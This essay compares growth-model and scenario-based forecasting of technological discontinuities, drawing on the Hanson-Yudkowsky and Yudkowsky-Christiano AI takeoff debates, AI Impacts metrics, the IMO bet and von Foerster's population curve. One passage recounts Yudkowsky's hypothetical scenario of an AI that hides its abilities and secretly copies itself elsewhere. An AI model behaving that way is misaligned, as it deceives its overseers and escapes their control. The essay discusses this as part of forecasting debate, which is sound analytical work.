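# Growth models and concrete scenarios as ways to forecast technological discontinuities

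## Two styles of forecasting and the meaning of a discontinuity

Technological forecasting means predicting when a technology will arrive, how well it will work and what it will change. Forecasters usually plot past progress on a graph and extend the line. This helps least when progress jumps far above the line or settles onto a steeper one, and forecasters disagree about how to predict such discontinuities. Some fit equations to long records of growth and base their forecasts on what the equations imply. Others work out, step by step, how a particular technology would arrive and what it would do. Much of the argument between them has been about artificial intelligence, where the two methods have led people to very different views of how suddenly machines could overtake human researchers.

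In *The Weak Inside View*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) raised the question of which method has the better record when the two conflict. His example was Moore's Law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every year and a half to two years. Human engineers produce that trend. If machines that think a million times faster took over the engineering, a forecaster who extends the graph would predict the same doubling time as before, while one who reasons about the causes would expect progress to speed up, though perhaps without being able to say by how much. Yudkowsky trusted the causal argument here, but when he wondered how such arguments had fared in the past, he could not think of a single historical case, adding "perhaps I only lack history".

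### Equations and stories

A formal growth model is an equation or system of equations for how a quantity such as output, cost or computing power changes over time. The forecaster fits it to data or sets its parameters from other evidence. A well-known example by the economist Robin Hanson appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts from their long public argument. In Hanson's model, growth runs at a steady rate for a very long time (a "growth mode") until a faster mode replaces it. Animal brains, humans, farming and industry each began a new mode. Hanson projected from the statistics of those transitions that the next one would take a few years at most, and that the doubling time after it would be between a week and a month.

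A concrete scenario is a specific sequence of events, with their causes, that leads from the present to a described outcome. Hanson also supplied a good example of this, which he presented in order to cast doubt on it. An imaginary company called UberTool finds a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

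It is tempting to think of the growth modeller as someone who only looks at data and the scenario writer as someone who understands causes. But how specific a forecast is and whether it rests on a mechanism are separate questions. Consider the curve

y = a + b / (t₀ − t),

which shoots off to infinity at the date t₀. This is hyperbolic growth: the growth rate itself rises with the size of the quantity. The research group Epoch AI included the curve among eight that it fitted to measures of AI ability in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and used in that way it is a description of some data points. Now suppose that a technology A improves at a pace proportional to the quality of the tools available, and that each improvement also adds an amount proportional to A. Then dA/dt = cA², and the solution is A = 1/(c(t₀ − t)). That is the same curve, with a = 0 and b = 1/c, but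 this time the forecaster has made a claim about causes. It can fail for a causal reason, for instance because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop of this sort, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. Yudkowsky credits I. J. Good with the idea that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion". A forecaster can write the loop as an equation or describe it in a story. But a story can be vivid without containing a loop. For example, a novelist might describe in detail the morning a machine seizes the power grid without ever explaining how it became able to do so.

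Forecasts therefore range from pure curve fits to narratives. A straight line through past chip speeds is a pure curve fit. A causal growth model has terms that represent real quantities, such as the number of researchers or the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A quantified scenario is a dated story whose steps are linked by numbers, so a reader can check whether the AI researchers of one year could plausibly have produced the AI of the next. A narrative describes events, and sometimes their causes, without numbers. UberTool is a narrative with a mechanism. Hanson's growth modes are close to a pure curve fit, so Yudkowsky responded by asking why the transitions had happened and whether the same causes were still at work.

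### Inside and outside views

People often describe the same dispute in terms borrowed from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* tells how those terms originated. In the 1970s, his team had spent about a year on a school textbook about judgement and decision making when its members estimated how long a finished draft would take. Their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team's own book took eight years.

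The team's two-year estimate was an inside view, a forecast from the causes at work in the case at hand. The expert's recollection gave an outside view, a forecast from how a reference class of similar past cases turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of this outside view a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. The general argument for the method is that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly right forecast, which the team's own estimate was not.

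The distinction between growth models and scenarios only partly matches the one between the "outside view" and the "inside view". Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, say that the inside view anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. But the textbook team reached its inside-view estimate of two years partly by extrapolating from how long two chapters had taken and how many were left. By 2021 people used the terms so loosely that Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed giving them up. Kokotajlo had heard people use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, for deference to experts and for the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo's lists of what people called outside and inside views both included the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI would arrive.

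Even an outside view in the strict sense requires someone to pick the reference class. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed the expectation of an intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, which allegedly had a success rate of zero. Hanson classed the explosion itself with farming and industry, and forecast that another such transition was perhaps overdue.

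Yudkowsky favored causal reasoning about a new kind of thing only where two other methods don't work, and he expected it to yield only loose, qualitative conclusions. The first method is precise calculation, which can predict an outcome nobody has seen before if every part of the problem is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket. The second is to use the statistics of earlier problems, which he preferred when the current problem resembles many of them and people tend to be optimistic about it. Most of the disagreement is over whether a given case is a new kind of thing.

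### How big is a jump?

"Sharp break" needs a definition before anyone can be right or wrong about one. The most thorough attempt comes from AI Impacts, a research project that studies past technologies for clues about AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Say the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate and took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a steady linear trend the formula is

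discontinuity = (new value − last value) / old yearly progress − years elapsed.

AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years of progress and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". Researchers also judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful, and if so, they call the discontinuity "robust".

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on what one measures. A new cotton gin might change the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of the cleaned cotton or the number of injuries, and a jump in one need not show up in another. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

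The size of a discontinuity also depends heavily on which curve is used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was around 400 years ahead in tonnage and displacement if ship size had been growing exponentially. A hyperbola also fits the earlier ships, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. (Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* used length and got about 40 years.) The hyperbola was flawed, since it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Still, a forecaster who trusted it in 1855 would have been much less surprised by the Great Eastern than one who trusted the exponential. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly show something else. This convention is reasonable, but it will tend to produce more discontinuities in any series that has been accelerating all along.

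A jump in level also differs from a lasting break in growth, where the slope changes. When the Fairey Delta 2 set the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of trend, a modest jump for this collection. But the record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and from then on it rose by 129 miles per hour a year. A forecast that misses a break in growth like this becomes more wrong every year, instead of being off by a fixed amount as it would be after a one-off jump.

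Recent AI progress shows that a one-off jump and a faster trend can be hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its general index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of the four measures in its 2026 analysis, these models show both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, a single straight line fits best. The cause is uncertain because the index speeds up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem with the research group METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, where a fitted break falls in February or March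 2024. The size of the change is also uncertain because Epoch's index has no natural unit, an objection made in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, so gaining twice as many points a year need not mean that capabilities are improving twice as fast.

Years are also an awkward unit for a field that moves this fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch treats this as a major advance, but it would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

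"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, or in which its effects transform the economy. "Fast" and "slow" refer to how long this takes. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one, because on a steep enough curve the whole takeoff can happen within a couple of years without any point falling far off the curve.

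### What would count as a good record

One reader of *The Weak Inside View* objected that a prediction without a date can never fail. If someone predicts that we will upload human minds to computers, and nobody has done so by 2060, the prediction just hasn't come true yet. Yudkowsky reasonably asked in reply whether forecasters should pretend to know a date they don't know. Another commenter suggested imagining that you have a million valuable tokens to spread over the next hundred years, and that you collect the ones you placed on the year in which the event happens. Forecasters who are uncertain about timing can still be scored if they write down their uncertainty as probabilities and describe the event clearly enough that a stranger could tell whether it had occurred.

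The standard way to score such probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose exactly one of ten technologies jumps in the next decade. A scenario writer gives four of them a 60% chance each, including the one that jumps, and gives the other six no chance. The squared gaps are 0.16 for the hit and 0.36 for each of the three false alarms, for a total of 1.24 and a score of 0.124. Somebody who knows only that about one technology in ten jumps would give each a 10% chance and get a better score, 0.09. With one false alarm instead of three, the scenario writer would have scored 0.052.

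This is why a list of famous correct forecasts is weak evidence. A fair comparison also has to count false alarms and include a baseline, which is the forecast one would make knowing only the case's category.

A plausible candidate for Yudkowsky's missing case shows how much work this takes. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, noted that the speed of individual processors, after decades of steady growth, stopped following its trend in 2004, for reasons that lay in the physics of the chips. It looks like a win for reasoning about causes. But a reader asked whether anybody had predicted it beforehand, and whether the same experts had predicted it before and been wrong. A researcher working for Muehlhauser went to look. Engineers had described one of the underlying problems, current leaking through very small transistors, in 1974. The industry's official roadmap warned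 in 2001 that chips could hit a wall as early as 2003. Yet the researcher found nobody who had said that they *would*, and the 2005 roadmap still had clock speeds rising by about 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition cut that to about 8%, after the slowdown was plain to see. (The roadmap's editors described such figures as targets, not predictions.)

I would be generous to call that half a hit, if a report could be generous.

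The engineers knew the mechanism and roughly the right date, but still did not commit to a forecast. Robert Dennard, who led the 1974 work, told the researcher that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". Some predictions of its end had been false alarms, and nobody in this exchange had counted them.

When dated forecasts are missing, a back-test can partly replace them by giving a method only the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Epoch AI back-tested its eight curves by fitting each one to an early stretch of data, measuring how far the forecasts missed the later results, then adding one more observation and repeating. On the three measures that showed acceleration, a pair of straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. But nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before those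 models existed, and knowing to divide the data there takes some hindsight.

This problem is worse for scenarios. Anyone can rerun an equation on data up to 1990, but a person writing a scenario today as of 1990 cannot forget what happened next. The only usable record is what people wrote at the time, and much of that contains no dates.

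## Debates between the two styles: Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The longest public debate on the subject began in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be almost without precedent. According to Hanson's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-programmed AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Both attributed the gap to their different methods.

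### What carries over to a new case

Yudkowsky reserved loose causal reasoning for new problems, and he considered a problem new if whatever produces the trend had changed. He accepted extending Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015, but not past the arrival of his hypothetical engineers who think a million times faster, because every point on the graph comes from human brains running at the same speed.

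How much does this argument deliver? If thinking were the only thing that went into better chips, an 18-month doubling would shrink to 47 seconds. But engineers also wait for factories and test results. Let s be the share of the 18 months that faster thinking can't shorten. Then progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / 1,000,000).

The factor is about ten if s is 10%, and about a hundred if s is 1%. Progress speeds up for any s below 100%, so the qualitative prediction is very likely to be right. But whether the world changes over a weekend or over decades depends on the value of s, which can't be derived from the causal argument. Yudkowsky accepted this limitation, and allowed that computing power might rise rapidly to some physical limit and then stop growing.

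Hanson disliked the contrast between "deep" causes and "surface" trends. Anyone who reasons about a hammer ignores most of its features, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. Weight and volume matter if you have to carry it, while texture and color matter if you want to hang it on the wall. So Hanson asked which simplifications, or "abstractions", had proved useful for the topic. For the growth of a broadly capable system, he wanted to use the abstractions of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky had worked out his own abstractions, which few other people used.

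Yudkowsky replied that abstractions have to come from somewhere. You can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock by noting that other people have. You can also work out from hemlock's chemistry what it will do to his nerves, which would work even if nobody had ever drunk it. Anyone who groups farming, industry and self-improving AI together is already making a claim about causes, and Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to defend that claim.

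Yudkowsky seems right that testing an abstraction on human economies tells us little about an economy where something other than humans does the research. Economists can't have checked growth theory against that case, because it hasn't happened. But Hanson's worry is also serious, because people who invent categories to explain a history they already know can't easily tell a good explanation from one they fitted to the facts.

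Hanson also cited a real case against stories of runaway improvement. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build still better tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand people video conferencing, hypertext and the first computer mouse the public had seen. The team is about as close to UberTool as any real example, but it never came close to a takeover. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that it fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", and thought that too little of what Engelbart's team produced improved its own ability to produce more. Both explanations fit the failure, so the case doesn't show which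 is right, but it is evidence against expecting a takeover whenever tools improve tools.

### Reference class tennis

Hanson's main argument for gradual change was that growth very rarely speeds up. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he argued that many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, and he thought it probably wouldn't cause a fourth jump unless growth economics gave some reason to think it was special. He added that the gains had spread more equally with each jump, which is evidence against a single winner.

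The count is less reliable than it sounds, because Hanson doesn't list the dozens of factors, and the odds depend on whether, say, writing, money and printing count as three factors or as parts of one. Three jumps are also very few to learn from. Hanson didn't rely on them heavily, though. When Yudkowsky asked in 2008 how surprising it would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, Hanson put the chance that it wouldn't continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

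Yudkowsky extended his complaint about reference class tennis, accusing Hanson of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as "the one true analogy". Hanson denied this and called the past transitions a "useful if weak data-driven prior".

The complaint identifies a real problem. Hanson picked the reference class by looking for sudden, lasting, worldwide increases in growth, so every member is a jump by definition. The class can suggest what a jump caused by AI would look like, such as how unequal the gains would be, but not whether AI will cause one. To judge whether it will, Hanson needs the count of factors, which is the weakest part of the argument.

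Yudkowsky also had favorite comparisons. In 2008 he was willing to compare self-improving AI only to the dawn of life, and only to convey the scale of the event. By 2021 his comparisons also included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander observed that someone committed to avoiding analogies should probably mention chimpanzees less often.

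### An audit of the 2008 predictions

By 2023 enough had happened in AI for a pseudonymous blogger to check the debate's predictions. The blogger used only the collected volume, which runs to more than 700 pages and includes an in-person debate from 2011 and a technical paper by Yudkowsky from 2013. Using a single book made it harder to cherry-pick either debater's hits or misses. The blogger selected predictions for which there was now strong evidence, mostly ones the debaters had made more than once, and asked whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by events.

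| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Auditor's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a vast hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
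| Does progress depend more on computing power or on insight? | Computing power and accumulated content | Insight | Hanson |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Very much | Not much | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | No, it takes many small ones | Yes, perhaps ten | Depends on the reading |

The auditor concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but conceded that weighting the topics differently could make it a draw.

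Few people would dispute the auditor's judgment that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky said that its entries about the real world were bogus because a sentence in a database isn't understanding. Today's language models don't need Cyc. The auditor gave Yudkowsky only a little credit on brain emulation, since both men had been very unsure about dates.

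Of Yudkowsky's predictions, the one about computing power counts most against him. He had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The deep learning boom is usually dated to 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Some commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and that sending modern research papers back to 2008 might speed up progress more than sending modern chips. They may be right, but someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would still not have expected the enormous data centers that were later built.

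The verdict on whether AIs would share what they had learned drew the strongest objections. The auditor pointed out that AI research had settled on neural networks, largely on one design called the transformer, and that engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one job to another. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would have decided this point in Yudkowsky's favor. Developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything from the old ones, which Christiano thought would be very surprising on Hanson's view. Other readers noted that merging two networks by averaging them generally works only if they started their training together.

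Hanson leads three to two on the clear calls, so accepting this one objection would put Yudkowsky ahead three to two. Christiano would also have given Hanson the question about human knowledge, which would tie the score at three. Hanson's two successes on sharing both come from a single expectation, that AI designs would converge, so they are hardly independent.

Developments in 2025 and 2026 have changed some of the calls:

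- The auditor had written that AIs were not yet agent-like enough to exchange what they know among themselves. They are now. AI agents work in teams and pass each other notes, plans and code in ordinary language. Yudkowsky had expected two AIs' thoughts to be in effect in different languages, so this helps Hanson, although Christiano's point about retraining still stands.
- The question about human knowledge has moved somewhat toward Yudkowsky. He had cited AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. The newer reasoning models also learn partly by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. But they start from networks trained on a huge amount of human writing, so Hanson still has a case.
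- The call on computing power is firmer, with companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

The main question, whether one AI will leave the rest of the world behind, was not among the calls. It is still open.

### Smooth trends and sudden thresholds

Christiano took over the case for gradual progress, though not in a very extreme form, since he gave roughly a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff. Christiano's argument was that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people want it, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make the worse version first. So before AI transforms the world very quickly, a weaker AI should transform it less quickly. Christiano turned this into a prediction that could fail: world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.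 (At the time it was doubling about every 25 years.)

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, Yudkowsky objected that two designs can be almost the same and still have very different effects. He noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not just fly somewhat slower. Chimpanzees, in his third example, have most of the machinery of a human brain but can't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon.

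Christiano answered that big jumps happen where few people are trying. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could make a great difference to those abilities. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they would spend so much on it that nobody would miss an easy improvement. Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so thorough. In his reading of history, important inventions often come from odd prototypes at the edge of a big field.

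Some arithmetic illustrates their disagreement about self-improvement. Suppose each improvement in an AI leads, on average, to k more. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) improvements, which is 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is 1.001, the chain is expected to grow forever. Yudkowsky had this threshold in mind when he compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces.

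Christiano looked instead at the speed of all AI research, by people and machines together. If AI had already doubled that speed, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12, the speed would go to infinity within a year. This is hyperbolic growth, and it means that even the "slow" takeoff could be over quickly once it started.

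The two pictures are more compatible than the debate suggests. If human researchers keep supplying new improvements, and each one sets off a chain, then AI multiplies their output by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. So there is a threshold, as Yudkowsky said, but if k rises slowly there is also plenty of warning before it, as Christiano said. Christiano expected the rise to take years. Yudkowsky thought that an AI mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it. We can't determine who is right from the reactor or the series of halving times, because both leave out how fast k rises.

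Yudkowsky also used concrete scenarios. In one, a company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, gives the next version ten times the computing power, and ends up with a system that hides its abilities and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere. He offered this as a counterexample to the inference from "an earlier system had 95% of the technology" to "an earlier system had 95% of the impact", and stressed that he was not predicting this particular course of events. The scenario only had to be possible to serve as a counterexample, though its many details would make it unreliable as a forecast. Yudkowsky then complained that the gradualists never offered a concrete story of their own to show what kind of AI could double the world economy in four years, despite all the regulations in its way, without being able to go much further.

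One reader of Alexander's summary pointed out that the GPT language models had mostly just continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. The blogger Gwern replied that nobody could have told from that trend the score at which a model would stop being a toy and become useful. This is a serious problem for growth models of AI, because a forecaster can predict the curve exactly and still not know what will happen when it reaches a given score. Christiano responded that he was happy to predict gradual change in money and jobs as well.

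Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a digest of a later discussion, Rob Bensinger argued that one should estimate the power of the first nuclear bomb from physics and spend little or no time on the record of the first steam engines and telescopes. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed that "entirely new physics" had been a good reason to expect a jump, but saw no comparable reason in AI. One participant had put the rate of discontinuities among technologies at 24%, but Shah thought the right starting figure for AI might be as low as 5%.

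### Predictions that came due

Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky to make predictions in advance if he wanted to claim that events had surprised the gradualists. They had trouble finding any on which they disagreed. As Alexander put it, Christiano thought everything would grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky thought everything would grow at a steady rate until we suddenly die. The two views therefore predict the same things until it is too late to settle a bet.

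Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the past. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overrating AlphaGo as a jump. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, falsified Christiano's view outright if the report was true. In the same transcript, he called a different result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano.

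Some claims from the 2021 exchange can now be checked. Christiano expected annual investment in AI to rise from around $10 billion into the trillions, and revenues probably to reach the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has since moved a long way toward Christiano's forecast, but revenues are nowhere near it. Christiano also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would start out earning less than $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Five doublings would bring that to less than $320 million, but AI coding tools now earn billions. Yudkowsky can't claim much credit here, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap. Christiano also predicted, on general economic grounds, that the chipmaker Nvidia could not maintain its large markup and would fall behind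 other companies exposed to AI, but Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one formal test, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils try to solve six hard problems. Christiano published the odds in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under contest time limits, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

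In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A reader of Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

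Yudkowsky won, but both of them did badly. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Soon after Christiano's post, one reader mentioned betting a play-money market on the question down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have been much better than either debater's.

Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should shift the odds between them by a factor of two. A person who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one, and one who had favored Christiano by nine to one should still favor him by nine to two. Even this shift is probably too large, since Christiano said that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had also warned that gold might be weak evidence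 of general ability, because specialized programs could handle the geometry and many of the easier problems. OpenAI's general-purpose model did not need such programs, so it exceeded what the bet required.

AI's progress to IMO gold was fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI judged that the five problems solved that year were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than any problem AI had solved. Christiano had said in advance that gold would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him. The 2024 result fit his theory that a slightly worse version would come first, but he lost the bet.

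It is also hard to say which method lost. Christiano wrote that the bet tested little about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and called it mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. The 2008 debate is hard to score for a similar reason. Hanson's correct predictions about sharing came from economics, but his admiration for Cyc came from taking an experienced AI researcher's lesson seriously. Yudkowsky reasoned about causes both when he dismissed Cyc, where he was right, and when he said that a desktop computer would be enough, where he was very wrong. Comparing the methods would require sorting the predictions by the reasoning behind them instead of by who made them, and half a dozen predictions from two people are too few to support much of a comparison.

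Audience opinion does not help settle the debate either. After the 2021 exchange, readers' survey responses moved from the midpoint of a nine-point scale to 7, toward Yudkowsky, and the probability of Christiano's four-year doubling on the forecasting site Metaculus fell by about 4%, to 69%. Those readers had heard new arguments, but none of the predictions had come due yet.

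## Long-run growth models checked against later history

The debates between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano produced few dated predictions, most of them recent. Models of long-run growth give us more to check, because researchers have been fitting equations to centuries of population figures for more than sixty years and have sometimes published the date at which the equation reaches infinity. The most famous date was Friday, 13 November 2026, when the world's population was supposed to become infinite. That day has passed, and the population is somewhat more than eight billion.

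### How a smooth equation can produce a break

Suppose that a population has N members and that dN/dt is the number it gains per year. In the simplest model, every member contributes the same amount however many others there are:

dN/dt = rN.

The growth rate is always r, so the population grows exponentially. It takes as long to double when it is large as when it is small, about 35 years at 2% a year, and it never reaches infinity.

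Most populations eventually run short of food or space. The usual way to represent this is to make the growth rate fall as N rises:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M).

The result is an S-shaped "logistic" curve that levels off at M, the largest number the environment can support. It describes fruit flies in milk bottles fairly well, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that humans might be an exception. Flies mostly compete with one another. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might cope with nature better than a smaller one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with N:

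dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k).

To solve this, put everything that involves N on one side,

N^(−(1+1/k)) dN = a dt,

and integrate both sides. This gives

N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t₀ − t), or N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k.

N becomes infinite at the date t₀. If the population is N₁ at time t₁, then

t₀ = t₁ + (k/a) N₁^(−1/k).

Every term on the right-hand side is finite, so the date is finite too. The growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t), so the time left before t₀ is k divided by the current growth rate. With k = 1, each doubling of the population takes half the remaining time, and a population growing at 1% a year has 100 years left, while one growing at 2% has 50.

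People living through this curve would see almost no growth for thousands of years and then very rapid growth. They might well look for the invention that caused the change, even though no special event happens anywhere along the curve. So an equation can produce an apparent break that nobody built into it.

Equations of this type can also be very sensitive to their starting values. The economist David Roodman gives an example in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His simulated economy starts with plenty of people but little technology, capital or education. When he set each of the scarce inputs to 0.03117 units, the economy barely changed for a long time and then exploded around the year 1800. When he set them to 0.03107, it dwindled.

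### The forecast of infinite population

Von Foerster and colleagues worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / T^0.99,

where T is the number of years left before 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%, which is small for figures that cover two thousand years. The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November. The exact day was a joke, and according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, it was von Foerster's birthday.

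This is how the formula compares with the real population, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked accurate, or even too cautious. The bibliography in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Yet the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then started to fall, as Roodman points out in an essay for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. For the formula to hold, the rate had to keep rising, to 2.5% by 1987 and 3.7% by 2000. Population is the accumulated result of past growth, so it stayed close to the forecast long after the growth rate had diverged. Anyone who checked the growth rate instead of the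 population could have seen the problem decades earlier.

The stated uncertainty of 5.5 years was also misleading. It covers only errors in fitting the curve, on the assumption that the population will keep following it. The much larger risk was that the equation would stop applying, which was bound to happen. Human populations hardly ever grow by more than about 4% a year, even when families are very large, and the formula passes 4% in 2002. A forecaster in 1960 could have worked out from human biology, without knowing future birth rates, that the curve would fail by about then.

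Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that population would approach infinity if growth continued as it had for two millennia. They did not seriously expect this to happen, but wanted to contribute to an argument about birth control. Optimists in that argument thought technology would always feed everyone, while pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the curve's good fit supported the optimists on food, since population had followed it through several technological revolutions. But they added that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

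### What broke the feedback

The 1960 paper only loosely explained why growth should rise with population size. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a better explanation by combining two ideas. First, more people have more ideas, and anyone can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Second, through most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed.

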